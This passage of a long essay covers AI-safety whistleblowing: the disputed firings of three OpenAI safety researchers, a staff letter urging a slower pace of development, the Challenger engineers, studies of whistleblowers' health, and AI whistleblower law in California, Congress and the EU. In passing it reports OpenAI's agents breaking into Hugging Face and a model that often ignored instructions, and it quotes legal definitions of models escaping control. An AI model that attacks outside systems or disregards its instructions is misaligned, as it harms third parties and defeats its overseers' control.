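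Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* sets out the different reasons the three say OpenAI gave them. Korbak says someone told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

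In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's safety committees that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, does not specify the further breach.

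Both accounts have some support. Hundreds of other OpenAI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" with the company's approval, and its chief scientist had published a warning, so the company was not punishing everyone who expressed concern. But the three had also worked closely with outsiders who were examining OpenAI's failures, and had pressed the company to keep its models' reasoning readable by humans. Without knowing what the alleged breach was, outsiders cannot judge whether it justified dismissal.

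Their colleagues may be in much the same position, and the firings could silence them even if OpenAI is telling the truth. As Understanding AI notes, a company that had retaliated would have every reason to deny it, so staff can learn very little from the denial. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang warning colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. If an event like this raised every threshold in the original group of ten by one, nobody would have a threshold of 0, and the letter would gather no signatures instead of ten.

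### What the protests changed

Coxon's post got a lot of attention. Axios counted 142 million views within about 36 hours, though many people presumably saw it several times. Senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Even Senator Ted Cruz, who had been one of the loudest supporters of beating China in AI, called the risks dangerous and frightening and said that guardrails were needed. Four days after the post, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

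It is tempting to conclude that one junior employee changed the industry's position in less than a week. The order of events makes that less likely:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Staff publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| August | OpenAI announces a pause in part of its model development |
| 4 September | State lawmakers urge the companies to slow down together |
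| 6 September | Pachocki publishes his warning |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace |
| 29 September | AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House |

Amodei had signed the staff letter in July, so he already wanted a way to slow development before Coxon resigned. He had also warned about catastrophe for years. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published and how much attention he received, but is very unlikely to have given him the idea.

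The letter has a somewhat better claim, because its vocabulary spread. Korbak, Wang and Balesni credit Wang with coining the term "pacing" in this sense. The lawmakers' letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), calls for initiatives to "pace the frontier", and Amodei titled his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The shared wording shows that the lawmakers and Amodei had read or heard about the letter, but not that it persuaded them. The lawmakers were already responsible for three of the strongest state laws on AI safety.

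The break-in at Hugging Face probably had more effect than either the resignations or the letter. It gave politicians a concrete example, and OpenAI announced its August pause in response to the problems its agents had shown. The break-in may well have helped the letter too, since OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack only a week before the letter launched. Separating these causes properly would require knowing what politicians and executives were planning before each event, and few of them have said.

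Coxon's clearest effect was in Congress. Representative Don Beyer responded to the news by writing that he hoped "warnings like these" would help his colleagues see the need for regulation. For Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Bernie Sanders, the post was more an opportunity than a reason to change their minds, since Lieu was renewing his support for a measure and Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence.

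Fortune (2026) reports that more senior people had issued similar warnings at least four times since 2023, and attributes the difference to reach and political timing more than to the argument. Coxon told AFP that he was "very surprised by everything", and Sharma had not expected his letter to spread widely either. Both are among the few resignations that became famous, so they don't show that people generally underestimate their influence. But they do suggest that success can depend heavily on timing, which the speaker can't control or easily foresee.

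Nothing in the autumn clearly slowed AI development. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. The accord that companies signed three weeks later was voluntary. On 28 August, a month after its staff published their letter, OpenAI had started training a model much more powerful than its best public one. OpenAI did cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, but it did so because the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by 19 November. Anthropic went public that day and closed at a value of $1.3 trillion.

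There was more progress on the tools the letter had asked for. In September Amodei had said that Anthropic would let outside evaluators check whether it kept its safety commitments, and in October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside evaluators too. By mid-November Zvi was describing OpenAI's evaluators as "somewhat embedded". According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures later that month on how well successive models predict text, and proposed that companies use this measure to track the pace of progress. Governments would need some such measure to enforce a slowdown. But these steps came from companies, whereas the letter had asked for an international effort supported by the American government.

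The letter also seems to have made some people more hopeful. Zvi wrote that it noticeably raised his hope that humanity would survive, partly because he had not known that so many insiders would sign. Kokotajlo made his published forecasts more optimistic, largely because of the letter, but stressed that they were guesses. One OpenAI signatory said the letter was the first thing he had seen that gave him hope that coordination was possible.

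## What warning and not being heeded does to people: the Challenger engineers and later studies

Nobody can yet know how the people who warned about AI in 2026 will feel in thirty years about having done so. The experience of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 gives some idea. They had good evidence and took it to people who could act on it, but the shuttle flew anyway, and seven astronauts died. Reporters kept in touch with several of the engineers for decades.

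### The night before the launch

Roger Boisjoly and Bob Ebeling worked for Morton Thiokol, the company in Utah that made the shuttle's booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of segments, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had burned past an inner ring. Six months before the *Challenger* launch, with the problem still unsolved, Boisjoly warned in a memo that it could end in "a catastrophe of the highest order".

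The sociologist Diane Vaughan later used the term *normalization of deviance* to explain why the shuttle kept flying. The damage had not yet caused a disaster, so people came to treat it as acceptable. Each safe flight made Boisjoly's warning less persuasive, although the joint was no safer.

Rubber stiffens in the cold, and the forecast for the night before the launch was 18 to 26°F (−8 to −3°C). On a conference call with NASA officials that evening, Thiokol's engineers argued for a delay, and their executives at first agreed. Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026), a report by Howard Berkes of the American radio network NPR, describes how the executives changed their minds. The NASA officials said the engineers could not prove that the O-rings would fail. One ring had leaked on a warm day, although the damage at low temperatures was much worse. Thiokol had an $800 million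 contract up for renewal and faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch. When the executives conferred in private, one told Bob Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then voted to overrule his engineers.

Brian Russell, a Thiokol programme manager who also opposed the launch, says NASA was asking for the impossible, because the engineers could show only that the cold greatly increased the risk. If the cold had raised the chance of disaster from 1% to 20%, they would have been right to object, but the shuttle would probably have flown safely and they would have looked like alarmists. AI safety staff who oppose a launch can easily end up in the same position.

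### Boisjoly's illness and second career

Boisjoly told the presidential commission that investigated the disaster about his memo and his objections. Colleagues and managers then shunned him, and Thiokol took him off space projects (McDonough, 2021, *Roger Boisjoly ’60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger to the Space Shuttle*). Boisjoly remembered only one gesture of support after he testified, a hug from the astronaut Sally Ride, who sat on the commission.

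His isolation was not always obvious, even to him. In *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly writes that he was officially coordinating the redesign of the seals, but other people presented his designs to NASA, sometimes after changing them without telling him. He did not know at the time that a senior executive had ordered staff to keep him away from NASA. He thought the company had isolated him subtly so that it could say he still had his job.

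Roger Boisjoly took medical leave for post-traumatic stress disorder. He had headaches, double vision and depression, shouted at his daughters and his dog, and skipped church to avoid people, according to an obituary quoted in Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly*. The Independent's *Engineer's seven years of misery for telling truth* reports that he also had a serious heart condition and could not work for five years. He attributed all of this to stress. But heart disease and double vision are not typical symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, so some of his illness may have had other causes.

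Boisjoly eventually built a new career as a forensic engineer and gave more than 300 lectures on ethics and organisations to companies, professional groups and universities. Ethics Alarms' *Ethics Hero Emeritus* (2012), a blog post, says that he took up lecturing partly as therapy. He remained angry, however. The Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012) reports that he sometimes chopped wood in the Utah winter to work off his anger. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing another seven astronauts, he wanted the government to abolish NASA and charge some of its officials with manslaughter.

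He seems to have felt much more anger than guilt. In 1987 he told Berkes that he had no regrets, because the engineers had been talking to people with the power to stop the launch. Ethics Alarms claims that he always felt he should have been able to prevent it. We give more weight to his own words, but we can't know from one interview a year after the disaster how he felt for the rest of his life.

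### Ebeling's guilt and the letters

Ebeling blamed himself. On the way to work that morning, he beat his hands on the dashboard and told his daughter Leslie, who also worked at Thiokol, that everyone on the shuttle was going to die. They watched the launch together in a company conference room. Some of the engineers had expected an explosion at ignition and relaxed when the shuttle cleared the tower, but Ebeling was still trembling. When it broke apart, he wept. Three weeks later he told Berkes that he could have done more.

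He still thought so in January 2016, when he was 89 and in hospice care at home. NPR's *30 Years After Explosion, Challenger Engineer Still Blames Himself* (2016) reports that he believed he had not argued the data well enough. He had prayed about it for thirty years and concluded that God should have picked somebody else for the job. Berkes reminded him that Boisjoly had come to believe they did all they could.

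NPR's *Your Letters Helped Challenger Shuttle Engineer Shed 30 Years of Guilt* (2016) describes how hundreds of people, many of them engineers, responded to that interview. Most tried to comfort Ebeling. Two key participants in the 1986 call who had not heeded the warnings also contacted him. They told him he had supplied the data and done his job, and should not take the blame because the decision had not been his. NASA sent a statement praising people like him for having the courage to speak up. When Berkes read it to him, Ebeling smiled and clapped.

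He died three weeks later. In NPR's *Challenger Engineer Who Warned Of Shuttle Disaster Dies* (2016), Leslie says it was "as if he got permission from the world" to let that part of his life go.

Nobody can tell which of the messages helped most. Strangers could offer sympathy, but they could not know whether a better argument would have changed the decision. The two men from the call were much better placed to judge, and they did not fault his argument. Ebeling was also close to death and may have been looking for a way to put the matter to rest. Still, his case suggests that managers who ignored a warning can help the person who gave it, even decades later and without giving up much themselves.

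### Blame and repair

Ebeling's guilt over failing to prevent the disaster and Boisjoly's anger at the people in charge are signs of moral injury. Both men had spoken up clearly and in time, so speaking up does not reliably protect people from it. It may even make the injury worse in one respect, because Ebeling, who knew of the danger and had tried to explain it, could not tell himself that nobody could have known.

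Russell has a more specific regret. When the executives rejoined the call and told NASA that Thiokol now supported the launch, he did not say that some people still disagreed. Speaking up might have mattered, because four of the top officials responsible for the launch later told the commission they had never heard about the engineers' objections. The NASA managers on the call had not passed them on. Boisjoly was therefore only partly right that the engineers had talked to the right people. But the managers already knew the engineers were worried, and we cannot know whether one more sentence from Russell would have made them tell anyone.

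This makes "you did everything you could" a risky way to comfort someone, because she can probably think of a call she didn't make. The men who contacted Ebeling told him instead that the decision had belonged to other people, which is true even if he could have argued better.

Allan McDonald, who supervised the engineers, had refused to sign Thiokol's approval for the launch. When a NASA official gave the commission a misleading account of the call, McDonald stood up at the back of the room and corrected him. Thiokol demoted McDonald, but members of Congress threatened to bar the company from future NASA contracts if it punished the engineers. The company then put him in charge of redesigning the joint. He told Berkes in 2016 that the successful redesign was "the best therapy in the world". The Los Angeles Times says his career was destroyed, which may describe the first months but not what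 happened later.

McDonald and Boisjoly worked for the same company, opposed the same launch and testified to the same commission. Afterward, McDonald led the repair, while the company kept Boisjoly away from the customer. McDonald seems to have recovered much better. Two people are too few to prove anything, and McDonald may simply have been more resilient. But the difference fits what people in AI ethics say about the strain of responsibility without authority, and it suggests that an employer who wants to help a critic who was proved right should let them work on the fix.

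Since April 2025, Russell has been repairing the harm in a smaller way, by speaking to NASA managers about listening to dissent under pressure.

### The health of Dutch whistleblowers

A few individual stories can't show how common such suffering is. *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues, 2018) describes what the researchers believed to be the first study to compare whistleblowers' mental health with that of other groups. They surveyed 27 people in the Netherlands who had reported misconduct outside their organisation, for example to an inspectorate or the media. They matched each one with five people from a large national panel who were of the same sex and similar in age, education and family situation. They also compared the whistleblowers with people from the panel who had cancer or whose health limited their ability to work.

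| Group | Severe mental health problems | Poor general health |
|---|---|---|
| 27 whistleblowers | 44% | 35% |
| 135 matched people | 7% | 14% |
| 130 people with cancer | 24% | 65% |
| 194 people with work disabilities | 34% | 67% |

"Severe" here means a score among the worst fifth of everyone in the comparison. The gap between the whistleblowers and the people matched to them is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a group of 27 gives only a rough idea of how large the gap is. The margin of error around the 44% figure runs from about 28% to 63%.

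The whistleblowers' rate of severe mental health problems was nearly twice that of the cancer patients, and the difference was statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for age, employment and other characteristics. Their conclusion that the two groups were about equally likely to have such problems overstates the evidence. With so few whistleblowers, the study could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

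Of the whistleblowers, 85% had severe symptoms on at least one of five scales, which covered anxiety, depression, sleep problems, distrust of others and agoraphobia. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because each scale is designed to count a fifth of the general population as severe. If the five were unrelated, 67% of ordinary people would reach that level on at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). The real figure must be lower because anxious people also tend to sleep badly.

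On the individual scales, which are more informative, about 54% of the whistleblowers had severe depression symptoms, 52% had severe sleep problems and 46% had severe anxiety symptoms, compared with 20% of the population on each. Nearly half scored high enough on at least one scale to suggest a mental disorder, while the same calculation would give at most about 23% of ordinary people. One weakness is that the population figures came from a 1986 manual, and people may have become more willing to report symptoms since then.

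The harm also seemed to last. About half of the participants had blown the whistle at least four years earlier, and they were no healthier than the others. But each half had only 13 or 14 people, so the study could have missed a moderate recovery. Problems with money and work probably explain some of the distress. About four in five participants said blowing the whistle had seriously harmed their work and their income, and none said it had improved their income.

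Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe reported even higher figures from the United States in 1999. Van der Velden and colleagues quote their findings that 84% of whistleblowers had severe depression or anxiety, 78% distrusted other people, 66% had suffered a severe financial decline, and 53% had problems with family relationships. These figures are hard to interpret on their own, because some people in any group would be anxious or short of money.

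### Losing faith and losing credibility

C. Fred Alford, a political theorist, thought whistleblowers' distrust went deeper than a natural reaction to retaliation. For *Whistleblowers: Broken Lives and Organizational Power* (2001), he spent time with a whistleblowers' support group and interviewed people about what had happened to them. Many had assumed that somebody in charge would want to know the truth, that the law would protect them, and that their friends would stand by them. When all of this turned out to be wrong, they lost beliefs that most people never have to question, and they could not get them back even if a new job replaced their income.

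Boisjoly's later views of NASA fit this description well. But some of what he had learned about the organisation was true, so a therapist would have been partly wrong to treat his distrust as a distortion.

Organisations can also use a whistleblower's distress against her. Kenny, Fotaki and Scriver (2018), in *Mental Heath as a Weapon*, found that some retaliate by presenting whistleblowers as unstable and unreliable to discredit what they say. Some employers even send them for psychiatric assessment. Van der Velden and colleagues cite the nursing researchers McDonald and Ahern (2002), who found that between 10% and 42% of whistleblowers in earlier studies had been referred for one as a reprisal.

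Suppose a hospital pharmacist reports that her manager has falsified safety records. He stops inviting her to meetings and starts checking all her work. After three months she is sleeping four hours a night, and she bursts into tears in front of colleagues. The hospital refers her to a psychiatrist "out of concern", then tells the inspectorate that its informant has been unwell. Everything the hospital says about her health may be accurate, but it has no bearing on whether the records are false, and she was well when she first reported them.

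This kind of retaliation probably makes people reluctant to get help. If a whistleblower thinks her employer might see her medical records or learn about her counselling, she has reason to hide her symptoms until they become severe. Researchers also need to be careful with figures like those from the Netherlands, since an employer could quote them as evidence that whistleblowers are unreliable.

The whistleblowers in *In the Grip of King Kong* mainly compared retaliation to violence or isolation. Boisjoly experienced mostly isolation, which is harder to prove than a dismissal, and he would have struggled to convince a court that his colleagues' silence was punishment.

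### Employees who expose corporate fraud

Alford and van der Velden's team started by finding whistleblowers, but Dyck, Morse and Zingales started with frauds and then worked out who had exposed each one. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), they identified 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and read about 800 news articles per case.

The company revealed the problem itself in 64 cases. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, or 17%, more than any other group. Auditors exposed 16 and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator that polices financial markets, exposed 10. Employees have an advantage because they may come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while an outsider has to look for it.

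They also suffered for it. In 82% of the roughly 17 cases where the public learned the employee's name, the employee said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with very different duties. George Galatis, an engineer at an American electricity company, appeared on the cover of *Time* magazine, but his colleagues turned against him and he said he would not blow the whistle again.

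The 82% is a rough figure. It includes a vice-president at HealthSouth who received a 27-month prison sentence for his own part in the fraud, so his job loss was hardly retaliation. It also includes a chief executive who resigned soon after forcing his company to disclose its wrongdoing and was running another company within a year. One executive appears in more than one case. Still, the study shows that being right offers limited protection, because everyone it counted helped expose something serious enough to end in a large settlement or a bankruptcy.

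The consequences depended heavily on the person's job. A year later, none of the 17 journalists who broke a fraud story had moved to a worse job, and three had moved to a better one. Among comparable journalists at the same publications, 12% had moved to a worse job and 10% to a better one. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where an outsider revealed the fraud. Disclosure benefits a journalist's employer but usually hurts an employee's or auditor's.

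Money seems to make a difference too. In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 7 of 17 cases (41%), compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues tested whether stricter regulation or flatter organisations explained the gap, and neither did. Rewards may therefore persuade some people to report fraud when they would otherwise keep quiet, as Vroom's formula would predict. But there is no such reward for reporting a danger that hasn't cost the government any money.

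These results are weak evidence of the odds that a warning will succeed. Every fraud in the study eventually came out, so an employee who tried to expose one and failed would appear only if somebody else later succeeded. The study also misses warnings that succeeded privately. Some of the 64 companies that revealed their own problems may have done so because a bookkeeper went to her manager, and nobody would have credited her.

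### Who ends up in a study

Van der Velden and colleagues recruited their participants through a Dutch expert group for whistleblowers and a government advice service. People mostly contact such organisations when they are in trouble, so the sample includes few employees whose managers quietly fixed the problem. Many such employees may not think of themselves as whistleblowers.

This can greatly distort the results. For example, if 220 of 1,000 employees who report wrongdoing suffer retaliation, the true rate is 22%. If one in ten of those 220 contacts a support organisation, but only one in 200 of the other 780 does, the organisation will hear from 22 people who suffered retaliation and about 4 who didn't. A researcher who surveyed everyone who contacted the organisation would find a retaliation rate of 85%.

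The true rate in this example comes from a 2011 survey of American workers, summarised by CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. In the survey, 45% of workers said they had seen wrongdoing. Of those, 65% had reported it, and 22% of the people who reported it said they had experienced retaliation. Most people who reported wrongdoing therefore did not think they had been punished for it. Near and Miceli (1996), in *Whistle-Blowing*, had already complained that myths about whistleblowers survive because scholars from different fields seldom combine their findings.

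The 22% figure covers everything that workers consider wrongdoing, which could include minor matters such as a colleague padding his expenses. Because the survey covers people in work, it may also miss those who lost their jobs for speaking up and never found another. It also misses retaliation that people don't notice, and Boisjoly did not fully notice his at first. An AI researcher who wants to tell a regulator about a dangerous model should expect a risk higher than 22%, but we know of no figure that fits her case.

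Famous cases are even less representative than the people who contact support organisations. People in AI often mention the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who said publicly in October 2024 that the company had violated copyright law in training its models. His concern was copyright rather than catastrophic risk. He died the following month, at 26. The San Francisco medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, a finding his parents dispute. His death is not good evidence of what speaking out does to people.

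### Findings that hold up

Although selection can exaggerate how common severe harm is, a substantial number of Dutch whistleblowers were seriously unwell when researchers surveyed them, unless they misreported their symptoms. Some may have been unwell before they spoke up, which the study could not check, but the researchers reasonably doubted that this was true of more than 80% of them. It is less certain whether such symptoms usually last for years, because people who recover may lose touch with the groups that researchers recruit from.

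The finding that named employees often lose their jobs is also fairly reliable, because Dyck and colleagues did not recruit anyone through a support group. It applies to people who publicly expose major fraud at large companies, and does not show that an employee who raises a concern with her manager faces the same risk.

Surveys of whole workplaces are the best source on what makes retaliation more likely, since they include people whose reports went well. CFO describes a survey of 3,288 employees of a mostly civilian military unit in the American Midwest, 37% of whom had reported some kind of wrongdoing in the previous year. INFORMS, the professional society whose journal published the study, says that both men and women suffered more retaliation when they had less support from others in the organisation. Women reported more retaliation than men overall, and having power in the organisation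 did not protect them. The retaliation was often less drastic than dismissal, such as poor performance reviews, closer supervision, or colleagues who stopped socialising with the person.

*Whistle-blowers face retaliation*, an article about related research, adds that punishment was more likely when the organisation had not resolved the complaint or when stopping the wrongdoing would hurt its performance. An AI company's performance would suffer if it had to delay a profitable model, so its employees have more reason for caution than the average worker in the 2011 survey.

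These are correlations. Strong evidence may make colleagues quicker to support somebody and managers slower to punish her. But support is one of the few factors a person can sometimes improve before speaking. The Thiokol engineers supported one another on the night of the call, though this was not enough to stop the launch. Almost nobody at the company supported Boisjoly afterwards, when he needed it for much longer.

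## Legal protection and practical help for AI whistleblowers

Laws against retaliation can sometimes stop an employer from firing a whistleblower. Most of these laws protect only people who report illegal acts, so they don't cover AI staff who report something dangerous but lawful. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the risks that worried the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter "weren't illegal yet".

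California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a manager or a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. New York also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so two colleagues at the same AI company could have different rights if one works in California and the other in New York.

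The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of publicly traded companies, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that their reports must concern securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of the financial regulator's rules. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so the act could protect an employee there who reported that the company had misled investors about a model's safety, but not one who reported only that the model was unsafe.

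### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and partly closed the gap. It applies to companies that train the largest AI models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid misleading statements about their compliance with it. The general law protects any employee who reports a violation of these duties.

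A smaller group, "covered employees", can also report a danger that breaks no law. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. The danger has to be specific and substantial, and it has to come from what SB 53 calls a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things:

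- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, points out that the definition excludes a cyberattack that a person directs, however large. It also excludes a model that contributes to hundreds of deaths one at a time. LawAI describes the threshold as fifty deaths, but serious injuries count too. An employee who has found a flaw usually can't say whether it could hurt 20 people or 200, and she may stay quiet because she isn't sure the law covers her. She may also not know whether she is a covered employee, since a court could decide that the term includes everyone who works on information security,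 or only a few people on the safety team.

Covered employees can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to look into the problem. SB 53 does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the person who reported a monthly update, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. However, the law does not forbid a company to work out who made a report, and if only eight people knew about a failed test, the company can narrow the source of an anonymous report about it to those eight.

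Reports to the state have some confidentiality protection, though LawAI also worries that they carry no guarantee of it. Covered employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. SB 53 also exempts the reports from public-records requests. The protection is weaker after the initial review. The Attorney General may pass a report to other parts of government after considering certain risks, and SB 53 lists those to trade secrets and security but not the risk to the employee.

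If a company retaliates, the employee can sue. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and in deciding whether to do so must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence.

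The official fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Breaking the rules on safety frameworks can cost up to $1 million per violation. The prospect of losing a lawsuit probably deters companies more than either fine.

SB 53 does not cover contractors, although AI companies often use them for red-teaming. An earlier version of the bill did, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

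### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which three Republican and three Democratic US senators introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as current and former employees nationwide. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. The bill sets no minimum number of victims for such a danger. People could report to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress.

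Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If it did not decide within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal jury. If she won, she would be entitled to her job back, twice her lost pay, and compensation. No employment contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration. The Office of Senator Chris Coons says in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were discouraging people from going to the government.

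Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to amend it. They are most concerned about the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which would require an employee to show both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could cite almost any response as a defence. They also want the bill to protect people who report to the public when other channels fail, and to treat any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

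The presumption could matter in disputes like one Sayidali and colleagues describe. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. If her objections counted as protected reports, the presumption would make OpenAI prove its explanation.

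The bill has two other gaps that matter to AI company staff. It does not mention equity, and courts have not settled whether a whistleblower can recover unvested shares, which may be worth far more than her salary. It also does nothing about immigration status, so an engineer on a work visa could win her case years after she had to leave the country.

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* presents stronger whistleblower protection as one of the few proposals that people who disagree about AI regulation in general can agree on. But Congress had not passed the bill by 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its main sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. If it does not pass before the current Congress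 ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

Congress could also weaken SB 53. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a proposal to override state laws on AI model development for three years and replace state safety rules with federal ones. If that happened without the whistleblower bill, employees in California might no longer be able to report many of the violations they can report now. If the whistleblower bill passed too, both employees and contractors could report breaches of the new federal safety rules as violations of federal law.

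### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, only since 2 August 2026, according to a European Commission statement quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. Before that, it protected people who reported such breaches only if their concern also fell under another covered area, such as product safety or privacy.

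The directive also allows a whistleblower to go public if she reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. Each member state puts the directive into its own law, so her remedies depend on the country. Someone who works in California for an American company would probably find it hard to rely on any of these remedies.

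The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models, has an online tool for whistleblowers. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, people with a professional connection to these companies can use it anonymously in any official EU language. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office sends confirmation within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that two of the office's three channels require a name, so insiders who want to stay anonymous need to check which form they are using.

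### An example: the missing test

Suppose a large AI company in San Francisco promises in its published safety framework to test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons. An evaluator learns that the company released its latest model without running the test, and she wants to report it. Her protection depends on whom she works for. The last column assumes that she is in the EU and that the company's work takes place there.

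| Her job | California law | Federal bill, if passed | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of the AI company | Protected | Uncertain | Protected if she reasonably believes the company broke the AI Act |
| Contractor of the AI company | Not protected | Uncertain | Same as an employee |
| Employee of an outside testing organisation | Not protected against the AI company | Not protected against the AI company | Probably the same, but unclear if the organisation is unpaid |

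In California, the employee has a fairly easy case. SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework, so she only needs reasonable cause to believe that the company skipped the test. She does not have to show that the model is dangerous.

If the company had promised the test only in a staff meeting, breaking that promise would probably not violate SB 53. The law would then protect her only if she were a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific danger. That would be hard to show, because nobody ran the test and she doesn't know what the model can do.

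The federal bill has the same problem even when the promise is in the published framework, because breaking the framework violates state law, and the bill covers violations of federal law but not state law. She would have to argue that the company had ignored a substantial and specific danger or had broken a federal law, for example by lying to investors. For this reason, Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add violations of state AI laws to the bill.

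The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and reduce serious risks. Skipping a test for biological weapons could well break that rule, but a company might argue that its other tests were enough.

In the United States, the employee of the outside organisation has the weakest protection. The AI company can't fire her, but it can cut off her organisation's access to its models. Her own manager may then ask her to keep quiet to protect her colleagues' work. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The Supreme Court set a partial precedent in 2014, when it extended Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections to employees of a public company's contractors.

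An employee who tells an outside evaluator about the missing test may not have protection either, because SB 53 does not list independent organisations such as METR as recipients. Someone in the position of Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, could therefore lack protection unless they had also raised the concern with a manager.

### Advice before reporting

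The evaluator would need a lawyer to work out most of this, and she could lose the protection she has by talking to the wrong person. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI insiders, can connect her with lawyers it has vetted and with sources of funding. The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers in several industries, offers legal and practical support. An employee who has just lost her salary may be unable to afford a lawsuit without such help.

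Many people need advice earlier, when they are not sure that anything is wrong. AIWI runs a service for them called Third Opinion. An insider sends a question through Tor, software that hides where a message comes from, and leaves out anything confidential. She and AIWI choose independent experts, AIWI contacts the experts, and they answer without learning who she is, according to AIWI's *Third Opinion*. For example, she could ask whether a model that can plan certain laboratory steps needs further testing, without naming the model or the company.

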